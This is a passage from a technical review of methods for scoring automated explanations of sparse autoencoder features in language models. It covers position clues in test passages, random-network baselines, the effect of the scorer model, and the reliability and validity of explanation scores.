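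Chen also tested whether the clues affect which of several explanations of the same feature scores highest. The same explanation scored highest in both sets for 36 of the 49 features. But the top explanation differed between two halves of the same set about as often as it did between the two sets, so ten passages per feature were too few to tell whether the clues had an effect.

### Scores on natural passages

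The natural passages also show that a scorer can do well without any clue from position. To build them, Chen ran GPT-2 small on web text and chose five places where each feature was active. Chen then cut a 64-token passage around each place, with the peak activation at a random position, and added five random passages. The middle-token rule scored 0.003 on these passages. Using the best single position for all features scored 0.015, even though that position was chosen using the true activations.

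Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it scored higher with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features. About 0.285 of the score came from within passages. Jev also outscored a rule that used the true activations to pick the best position for each feature, which scored 0.171. Memorization is unlikely to account for these results, because Chen computed the activations for the study and nobody had published them.

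Llama 3.1 8B also passed the shuffled control, scoring 0.194 against the control's 0.019. But it beat the rule that uses a separate position for each feature on only 25 of the 49 features, no more than expected by chance.

These results are good evidence that the scorers used the explanations, but much weaker evidence that the explanations were good. A correlation of 0.331 accounts for only 11% of the variation in activations, and the test can't show whether the rest is due to the explanations, the scorer or the features.

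Chen wrote the preprint alone and had not yet released the code, so other researchers have had little chance to check the work. The comparison of centered and natural passages covers a single SAE on a small, old model and uses one commercial scorer whose design and training data are secret. Chen didn't test any current closed language model as a simulator. More data supports the finding that the tests contain these clues than the finding that the clues do little harm.

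### Repairs

Cutting passages at random positions removes the clue from centering. Chen built and tested such passages, but they are easy to get wrong. An earlier attempt joined four centered snippets into one longer passage, so the peaks still fell in the middle of each snippet, and a rule based on those four positions scored 0.496. Researchers also need to put the model's usual start marker before each passage when they compute the activations. Without it, the first real token accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation, and the results hardly correlated with Neuronpedia's.

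The bound implies a remedy for the marks, which is to copy each inactive passage's marks from a randomly chosen active passage of the same length for the same feature. Active and inactive passages would then have the same distribution of marks, so any rule based on marks alone would score 0.5 on average. Chen proved this but did not build such a test, so nobody knows how language models would score on one.

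The order of the passages is a different matter, because any test that mixes top and random passages will include some that are more active than others. Chen's natural passages also differ in activity, with an average $\eta$ of 0.166. The proposed remedy is to report the within-passage part of the correlation separately.

Chen also recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule next to every score. A score would count as evidence about an explanation only if it beat that rule and a shuffled explanation brought it down to the rule's level or lower. This standard is sensible for judging how impressive a score is, but too strict for testing whether the scorer used the explanation. A scorer that used the explanation but judged only the words, not the marks, could score 0.84 on Neuronpedia's items and still fail, because the rule gets 0.98. Rerunning the stored scorers with shuffled explanations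 would test this more directly, but Chen doesn't report doing so.

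## What does a high score on an untrained network show?

Researchers can shuffle explanations to test whether a scorer used them, and randomize the network's weights to test whether a high score depends on the network having learned anything. A language model with random weights can't predict text. If its features score as high as a trained model's, a high score alone is no evidence that researchers have found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and found that the two models' scores were often close.

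### Randomizing a language model

The study used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A Pythia model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model's layers then process these embeddings.

Heap and colleagues compared trained models with three kinds of random model. In the first, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the last layer's output into predictions. The third was the model at "step 0", before training began. Its weights can differ a lot in size from trained ones, which the first two schemes avoid.

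Another control should score no better than chance. It kept all the trained weights but replaced a token's embedding with fresh random noise each time the token occurred, so the model received a different input every time the word "vegetables" appeared.

For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text. They then used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and score the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. They used the ranking version of the score, in which guessing gives 0.5.

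### The scores

In Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. Heap and colleagues show the averages only in graphs, but they list the scores of 16 randomly sampled features for each version of this model, two from each of eight layers. The table gives averages for these features. Token entropy, in the last column, is low when a feature activates on only one or a few distinct tokens.

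| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Fuzzing score | Fuzzing score, last three sampled layers | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| All weights random | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Control (noise as input) | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Each score is based on only 16 features, so the differences between 0.84 and 0.87 are too small to interpret. The trained model's lower score in the later layers is based on six features and may also be due to chance, but it would be expected if later features in a trained model are harder to put into words.

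The control also helps address a concern from Chen's work that a scorer could pass a fuzzing test by using the positions of the marks. If Llama had relied on the marks, it would probably have done well on the control's features too.

The scores did separate trained from random models when the models were small. The random versions of Pythia 70M scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Similarly, explanation scores in Anthropic's 2023 study clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. More SAE training doesn't seem to change Heap and colleagues' results, because they got similar ones with a billion tokens on two of the model sizes.

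### Why a random network has explainable features

A random network still carries the identity of each token. The SAEs in this study read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the layer adds. The stream starts as the token's embedding, so the embedding remains a term in the sum at every later layer. Random layers add other terms, but nothing makes those terms cancel the embedding. The input token stays easy to read even in some trained models. When Belrose and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, directly into predictions, the top prediction was often the input token in more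 than half the layers.

Random embeddings are also easy to tell apart. The stream in Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 numbers per token, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A feature that points along the embedding of "vegetables" will therefore hardly respond to other tokens. An SAE in this study had 64 times as many features as the stream has numbers, or about 262,000, which is enough for five features for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

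One feature from layer 24 of the fully random model picks out the word "vegetables" by its fixed embedding. The feature's explanation, that the word "vegetables" appears consistently, scored 0.96. In the control, the word has no fixed embedding, so no feature can pick it out this way.

Heap and colleagues consider two broader mechanisms. Text may already consist of many rare ingredients, only a few of which are present at once, and a random network may preserve that structure. If the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists the ingredients and is mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which changes the ingredients' directions but leaves $z$ the same. Alternatively, random networks may create such structure. In small simulations, an SAE described a random network's output with few features nearly as well for noise inputs as for inputs made from sparse ingredients.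 Heap and colleagues found some support for both mechanisms and leave open which matters more.

By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in a 2024 study that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this study, suggest that concepts in language tend to be rare and to line up with particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

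### No evidence of learning?

A high average explanation score for an SAE on a large model is no evidence of learned computation. If trained and random networks both average about 0.86, that score can't be used to tell them apart.

Scores were also insensitive to some large differences between SAEs. On Pythia 1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs, with only twice as many features as the stream has numbers and four features active at a time. These reconstructed the model's activations much worse than the standard SAEs but had similar explanation scores. However, scores for SAEs trained on just one million tokens fell sharply in later layers, so the score can detect some failures.

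Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones, and the sceptical reading goes too far if it implies this. Their paper first circulated in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. For the ICLR conference in 2026, they changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which identifies the metrics as the problem.

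### A correct report about simple features?

A more favorable reading is that the high score is correct, because the explanation "the word vegetables" does predict when its feature activates, even though the network is untrained.

People made this argument soon after the paper's first version appeared. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares the finding to the dead salmon study, which cast doubt on much brain-imaging research. One commenter points out that single-token features are the easiest to explain, and that all three examples from random models in the paper's appendix at the time were single-token features. Another blames the way researchers evaluate SAEs and bets that features from random networks are much worse.

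The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 study, which found many single-token features in its random one-layer model, such as features for "span", "file" and "nature". The team couldn't make much sense of the others.

The Pythia data mostly support this reading. Features in the random models had low token entropy, and those that activated on a wider variety of tokens tended to score lower. So the high averages came largely from features that really are simple.

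Some of the high-scoring explanations look wrong, though. In the fully random model, the explanation "polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.946, but in all five examples listed for that feature, the active token is the fragment "cou", as in "couple". Another explanation, which describes a place or group where people gather, scored 0.937, but its feature activates on part of the name Ethel or Ethelwald in every listed example. Features in random models often respond to several unrelated tokens, and the listed examples may show only one of them, so these explanations could be partly right. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every high-scoring explanation in a random network is accurate.

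If this reading is right, a score can support a claim about one explanation, but an average score doesn't support the claim that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, even though researchers often want to use it that way.

### Averages and abstractness

Heap and colleagues themselves put much of the blame on averaging. A single-token feature and a feature for a broad concept can both score 0.95, and an average treats them alike. They had expected the trained models to have more abstract features, and they used token entropy as a rough way to check:

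$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ across its strongest examples. If the feature activates only on "vegetables", that token's share is 1 and the entropy is 0. Spreading the activation over more tokens raises the entropy.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. It also distinguished the versions of Pythia 6.9B, which the average score had not done. But entropy alone can't identify abstract features, because the control had the highest entropy, and its features activated on many different tokens with no pattern the explainer could find.

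A high score is more informative when entropy is also high. Among the listed features, 4 of the 16 from the trained model had an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8. None of the 48 from random models or the 16 from the control did. These cutoffs are arbitrary and the sample is tiny, but the full plots also show that only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well explained.

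One of those four features, from layer 20, has an entropy of 0.64 and activates on parts of surnames. Its explanation describes it that way and scored 0.90. But all five listed examples are about actresses, including Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman, so the feature may be more specific than its explanation. A fuzzing test with random marks in the same kind of passage would rarely reveal this difference.

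Token entropy is also a poor measure of how much a feature depends on context. A feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy of 0, the same as a feature that activates on every "stop", even though the network has to combine two words to compute the first feature. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and don't claim to measure abstractness directly. A better measure would compare a feature's activations on the same token in different contexts.

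### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

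When all the planted features were equally common, an SAE design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and two other designs recovered about as few. Those three designs still reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

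This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee finding the right features, at least in data this simple. It doesn't directly test explanation scores, because the planted features have no text to explain.

The second experiment did produce explanation scores. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with one of these partly or wholly random:

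- The frozen decoder kept its random starting directions throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder could move, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder kept its random weights, so that training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 features from each SAE and judged 100 passages per feature, half of which activated the feature. For BatchTopK, average accuracy was 0.90 with normal training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder (0.87 in the abstract). With the frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. These scores come from a single training run of each SAE.

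Korznikov and colleagues argue from the 0.88 that a high score doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They calculate that the permitted directions have less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of including any given meaningful direction, but this calculation rules out only an exact match. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is far above the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so a soft-frozen feature can learn a great deal.

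A bigger problem is that explanation scores depend on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines, the encoder trained freely on a trained model's activations. Its features could be perfectly explainable whatever the decoder did, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that random features get high scores.

The frozen encoder is a much better test, and the score did distinguish it from the normally trained SAE. The normally trained SAE's features averaged 0.90. Since no score can exceed 1, at least two thirds of them must have scored above 0.7, compared with about 30% for the frozen encoder. Even that 30% may partly reflect what Gemma learned, because the random encoder still takes a trained model's activations as input. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise found patterns in most random directions in BERT.

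Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap between the SAE and each baseline on every metric. For explanation scores, the gap to the frozen encoder is the most useful, because only that baseline makes the features' activation patterns random.

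## How much does the score depend on the scorer model and the test set-up?

Two research groups can report different scores for the same explanation of the same feature because they used different scorers, prompts or passages. If the difference is the same for every feature, scores from different papers aren't comparable, but the ranking of features doesn't change. If the difference varies between features, it also changes which features look well explained.

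### Weak and strong scorers

A weak scorer can give a good explanation a low score. Suppose a feature responds to characters from Greek myth and its explanation is correct. A small model that doesn't know who Briseis was will mark a passage about her as inactive, which lowers the explanation's score. In 2023, OpenAI judged GPT-4's predictions worse than human ones, so the scorer probably caused some of the low scores in that study. In Chen's test on natural passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored well below the commercial model Jev.

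Earlier comparisons mostly pointed the same way. As van der Ben and colleagues summarize them, Paulo and colleagues got lower detection and fuzzing scores with a smaller scorer. Puri and colleagues found in *FADE* that scores also depend on how the prompt is written and whether it includes worked examples.

A capable scorer can make the opposite mistake and give a poor explanation a high score. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints one of its tests in full. The scorer sees 15 short passages together, five of which mention something round or circular, such as a crater or a flying disc. Most of the others are about unrelated things, such as traders and Facebook. The explanation names round and circular shapes, but a good scorer could probably have picked out the five even if the explanation had been only "geometry". Applied to ordinary text, "geometry" would also wrongly flag mentions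 of triangles and squares. A shuffled explanation wouldn't reveal this problem, because it gives the scorer no hint at all.

The prompt also affects how strictly the scorer applies an explanation. The *C2R* prompt includes an instruction not to interpret the explanation too specifically. The purity prompt that van der Ben and colleagues took from *FADE* includes an instruction to choose the lower rating when in doubt. A passage about the eleventh round of a racing series might well count as a match under the first prompt but not the second.

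### Replacing the scorer

Jin and colleagues scored features from five kinds of SAE with GPT-5-mini, then repeated the scoring with the larger GPT-5. They sampled 128 features per SAE. The last column of the table shows how closely the two sets of scores agreed across the features of each SAE.

| SAE | Average with GPT-5-mini | Average with GPT-5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
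| BatchTopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

The larger model gave slightly lower averages for all five SAEs, so a stronger scorer doesn't always raise the score. The average drop was 0.0045, or about one extra wrong answer for every 15 features. The SAEs stayed in the same order, but this is weak evidence for how the first four rank. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs five times with different random seeds, these four all averaged between 0.930 and 0.931, with margins of 0.005 to 0.012.

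Individual features did change rank, as is likely when most scores are close together near the top of the scale. A correlation of 0.81 means one scorer's results account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's. The comparison is good evidence that the choice between these two scorers hardly affects an SAE's average score, and weaker evidence that it doesn't matter for choosing features. The two models also come from the same company and probably process text in some of the same ways.

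In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro both write and grade statements about SAE features, so it might have favored its own work. To check this, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grade the statements again from the same evidence and rules, without seeing DeepSeek's grades or reasons. The two graders agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for statements about what a feature does to the model's output, and on 80.4% for statements about how a feature's input and output are connected.

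Neither figure measures agreement on ordinary explanation scores, which concern what activates a feature. Agreement beyond chance may also be modest. If each model passed 80% of the statements, two models would agree on 68% of them by chance, and the kappas would be about 0.60 and 0.39. The two human researchers agreed with DeepSeek more often, but the sample was small and chosen to include clear failures.

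A pass mark makes small differences between scorers matter more, because a scorer that is one point stricter turns a borderline pass into a fail. Anyone who keeps only the features that pass would have a noticeably different set after changing the scorer.

### Varying everything except the scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, always using Google's Gemini Flash, and varied other parts of the procedure. They studied simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss one. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and changed one thing at a time:

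- They took passages from four text collections: the Pile (a general mix), C4 (web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
- They drew passages from the Pile five times, each time picking ten at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- They had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini explain each feature from the same ten passages.
- They scored each explanation alongside three paraphrases of it.

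To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' underlying scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's scores across repeats of the test. Suppose one feature's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across repeats. If the features' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If they have a standard deviation of 0.02, the ICC is 0.14, even though the test is just as steady. A low ICC can therefore mean that scores vary a lot between repeats, or that the features all score about the same.

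The study follows the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is good. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
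| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on its score, except in fuzzing. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made them look too similar. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the Pythia paraphrases, the ICCs for simulation and detection were still about 0.8 or higher. Changing the passages had a much larger effect, and no measure reached an ICC of 0.5 when the sample of passages or the text collection changed.

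### Bunched scores and near-chance scores

The detection scores had a low ICC but were fairly steady in absolute terms. On Pythia, where the ICC was 0.178, a feature's score moved by about 0.05 between draws, which is the effect of one different answer among ten active or ten inactive passages. The features' underlying scores differed by even less, about 0.02. The test would consistently show whether a feature scores nearer 0.6 or 0.9, but it would not consistently rank features that all score about 0.6.

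Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of change and shouldn't be used alone. But their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while the median scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests were above 0.7. If the scorer could hardly do the task, its scores reveal little about how reliable fuzzing is when the scorer can do it. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust this version of the test, but a weaker reason to distrust fuzzing in general.

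Their detection prompt may also have caused problems. It asks the scorer which passages have the feature, but then tells it to answer according to whether a sentence is "correctly labeled" or its tokens are "mislabeled". Those instructions make sense for fuzzing, but detection passages have no marked tokens.

### Less consistent than chance?

Simulation rankings from repeated draws have negative ICCs, so Van der Ben and colleagues call them "less consistent than chance". The confidence interval for Pythia doesn't support this, because it includes zero (−0.073 to 0.036). The interval for Apertus only just excludes zero (−0.094 to −0.006).

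Even a clearly negative value wouldn't show that the rankings were worse than random. For the draws, the study uses a version of the ICC that treats any shift shared by all features as noise. With $k$ draws, the estimate is:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{M_B-M_W}{M_B+(k-1)M_W}$$

$M_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores, and $M_W$ is the variance of a feature's scores across the draws, averaged over all features. If one draw raises every score and another lowers every score, $M_W$ grows while $M_B$ stays the same.

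The average simulation score on Pythia varied widely across the five draws, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Even if features kept exactly the same order in every draw, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between their scores, shifts of this size in the averages would give an ICC of about −0.025.

The real rankings were much less consistent than that. Removing the shifts with the study's reported averages and standard deviations gives an ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The rankings are therefore slightly consistent at best, and their reliability is still very poor.

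The shifts between draws are odd. The averages over 239 Pythia features differ by up to 0.65, when they should differ by only a few hundredths if each feature's passages were an independent random draw. The five draws also rank in the same order for both language models. One draw averages −0.12, which is hard to explain because even a useless explanation should average about zero.

The instability may arise because the software picked passages of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. If the scorer also tends to give higher numbers to passages early in a list, scores would rise when the strongest passages came first and fall when they came last. Van der Ben and colleagues don't discuss this, so it is a guess. If it is right, much of the instability comes from this set-up and not from the simulation score itself.

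### New explanations or new passages?

Each draw also produced a new explanation, so a change in score could come from the explanation, the test passages or both. This might explain why Chen found far higher reliability. Chen kept the explanations fixed and split the test passages into halves, and the estimated reliabilities of the simulation scores were 0.925 and 0.888.

New explanations probably account for only part of the gap. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash wrote different explanations from the same passages, and the simulation scores still had ICCs of 0.57 and 0.44. Their explanations for Pythia features were less alike (average cosine similarity 0.85) than those from different draws (0.89). If new explanations were the main cause, changing the explainer should have lowered the ICCs at least as much as changing the draw. One Pythia feature's five nearly identical explanations still got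 very different simulation scores, which also suggests that the passages contribute to the gap. Researchers therefore can't judge a score's stability by comparing the texts of the explanations.

Another likely reason is the amount of data behind each score. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per passage. If the scorer followed that prompt, each correlation was based on perhaps 10 or 20 numbers. Correlations between two unrelated series have a standard deviation of about 0.33 with 10 numbers per series and 0.23 with 20. The scores within each draw on Pythia had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so chance alone could produce most of their spread. Chen's natural passages had 64 tokens each, so 10 passages gave 640 predictions.

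### When the text collection changes

A score can change with the text collection and still be reliable. For one Pythia feature, the explanations from three collections are about bacteria and infections, but the explanation from GitHub code is about computer viruses. The simulation scores are similar, from 0.69 to 0.88. The feature may respond to a broad idea of infection, and each explanation may be right for its collection.

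A feature from Apertus is harder to interpret. Its explanations were about headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. These explanations share no obvious theme, but all scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues present this as an example of stability. It could equally be a warning that a steady score doesn't mean researchers have found what the feature responds to. Similarly, the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset.

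The study reports that reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text, so differences in subject matter can't fully explain the poor reliability. The choice of collection also affects which features researchers can score. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile sample and only 215 in the Wikipedia sample.

### The ten best features

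Someone who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study needs the top of the ranking to be stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the overlap between top-ten lists by intersection over union (the Jaccard index) and divided it by the value expected for random lists, so a score of 1 means the overlap is no better than chance.

When only the wording of the explanation changed, the result for detection on Pythia was 42.9, which corresponds to nine shared features out of ten. When the draw changed, it was 2.1 (confidence interval 0 to 3.2), which corresponds to fewer than one shared feature on average. The result for simulation when the draw changed was 0.8 (interval 0 to 1.8), so its top ten could have been random.

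Similar averages can hide differences in which features score best. Gemini Flash's and GPT-4o-mini's explanations for Pythia averaged 0.643 and 0.637 on detection, but their lists of the ten best features overlapped only 2.6 times as much as expected by chance. The features' scores are so close together that a small change in one is enough to move that feature into or out of the top ten.

### Does the set-up matter more than the SAE?

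The study's main claim is that the four changes to the procedure together account for more variation than SAE design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation, the text collection for 38% and SAE design for 2%. The percentages for all five factors add up to about 100 without including the lasting differences between features, so they describe only the variation that those factors produced.

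The comparison is also uneven, because it compares the total of four sources of variation with just one, the SAE design. This usually doesn't matter, since the text collection alone accounts for more variation than the SAE design for every measure on both models. But for detection on Apertus, the SAE design accounts for 15%, more than either the explainer (9%) or the wording (13%).

That last result fits the average detection scores on Apertus, which were 0.70 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.62 for the Matryoshka SAE. This difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is medium to large on the scale Van der Ben and colleagues use, although they call all the differences between SAEs on Apertus small. The same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.60 in the experiment with repeated draws. That drop of 0.10 is larger than the 0.08 gap between the two SAEs, which is good support for the warning against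 comparing scores across papers.

### How reliability limits validity

A score that is mostly noise can't agree closely with anything else. Suppose that a measured score $X$ is the sum of a stable part $T$ and random noise $E$, and that the noise is unrelated to both $T$ and some outside standard $Y$, such as how useful people find the explanation. Then:

$$\text{corr}(X,Y)=\text{corr}(T,Y)\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}\le\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

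A score's correlation with any outside standard can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, because the correlation would be at most 1 even without measurement error. Detection on Pythia had a reliability of 0.178 under repeated draws, which limits the correlation to √0.178, or about 0.42. For Apertus, where reliability was 0.071, the limit is 0.27. Even if detection measured exactly the right thing, a single short test of this kind would account for at most 18% of the variance in usefulness between Pythia features.

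The limit depends on the test, so it doesn't apply to all detection scores. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.50 between detection scores and human scores, which would require a reliability of at least 0.25 if their errors were unrelated. When people and the scorer judge the same passages, as they did in *C2R*, they probably share errors. Their agreement can then exceed the limit, because an unlucky choice of passages affects both sets of scores in the same way.

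More data raises the limit. If one test has reliability $R$, the average of $m$ independent tests has reliability:

$$R_m=\frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}$$

Averaging five draws would raise the reliability from 0.178 to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. A single longer test can have much the same effect. For detection, Van der Ben and colleagues used 20 passages per feature, while Paulo and colleagues used 200. If all the noise came from the choice of passages, a test ten times as long would have a reliability of 0.68 and a limit of 0.83. SAEBench uses 14 passages and *C2R* uses 15, so their scores for single features deserve particular caution.

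This noise has less effect on averages over many features. If the errors are independent, an error of 0.05 per feature shrinks to about 0.003 in an average over 250 features. The error doesn't shrink if the set-up shifts all the features' scores together, as the draws did for simulation.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test with several random draws before interpreting its scores. They suggest treating results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap between top features is less than twice that expected by chance. Their reporting checklist for papers covers the text collection, the method of choosing passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer and its prompt, which researchers should also report.

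## Do the scores pick the right explanation when the meaning is known?

A repeatable score can still rank the wrong explanation highest. Researchers can check for this by scoring right and wrong explanations of units whose meaning they already know. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scoring formulas, Pearson correlation was the best at picking the right explanation, but only when computed over a whole dataset. It was among the worst under top-and-random sampling.

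### Kinds of known meaning

The output neurons of a classifier are the easiest case because training assigns their meanings. An ImageNet classifier has one output neuron for each of 1,000 categories, and training raises the goldfish neuron's activation on pictures of goldfish and lowers it on everything else. GPT-2 likewise has one output neuron per token, which holds the probability that the token comes next, and researchers can check in the text whether it did. Hidden neurons and SAE features have no assigned label, and many respond to things that no category name covers.

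Some units inside a network have labels. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to human labels. A concept bottleneck model has a layer of neurons trained to match labels, such as the color of a bird's wing, and predicts the species from those neurons. These units look more like hidden features, but their labels describe what researchers wanted each unit to detect, which may not be exactly what it detects. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, the bottleneck neurons matched the bird labels 96.8% of the time and the probes 89.8%.

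The exact meaning of a function written by hand is known from its code, but no network learned the function. Researchers can also plant features in synthetic data, where they know each feature's direction and when it is active. An SAE then has to learn the features as it would in a real model, but the data contains no text for an explanation to describe.

Some papers only assume that the meaning is known. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) treats Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features as "gold" and has GPT-4.1-mini rate how similar a new description is to the existing one. Neuronpedia's descriptions are generally automated explanations themselves, so a high rating shows that two explanations agree, and both could be wrong.

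### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues start from a correct explanation and damage it in two ways. Let $c_i$ be 1 if input $i$ fits the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. To imitate an explanation that is too narrow, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half:

$$c_i^-=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

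To imitate one that is too broad, they keep all the positive labels and add about as many false ones at random. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs fit the original explanation, then:

$$c_i^+=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_i=1\\ 1 \text{ with probability } \frac{m}{n-m}, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{if } c_i=0\end{cases}$$

A good score $s$ should fall in both cases. For a unit with activations $a$, the expected change is:

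$$\Delta s=\mathbb{E}\left[s(a,c^{\pm})-s(a,c)\right]$$

Each check measures the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula passes if this share is above 90%.

The team ran the checks on eight sets of units: the output neurons of two image classifiers, hidden neurons from two image models, the bird neurons and probes, and the output neurons of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. Nobody knows what the hidden neurons mean, so the team gave each one the category that overlapped most with its strongest 0.5% of activations. All the labels came from the data rather than from a model's predictions, so the checks test the scoring formula without the scorer's mistakes. The table gives averages over the eight sets. AUC is the ranking version of the detection score.

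| Formula | Score fell when labels were removed | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

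Recall fails completely when labels are added, because extra labels can't lower the share of active inputs that are labeled. Precision is near 50% when labels are removed, because a random half of the labels is, on average, as precise as the whole set, so the score goes up about as often as down.

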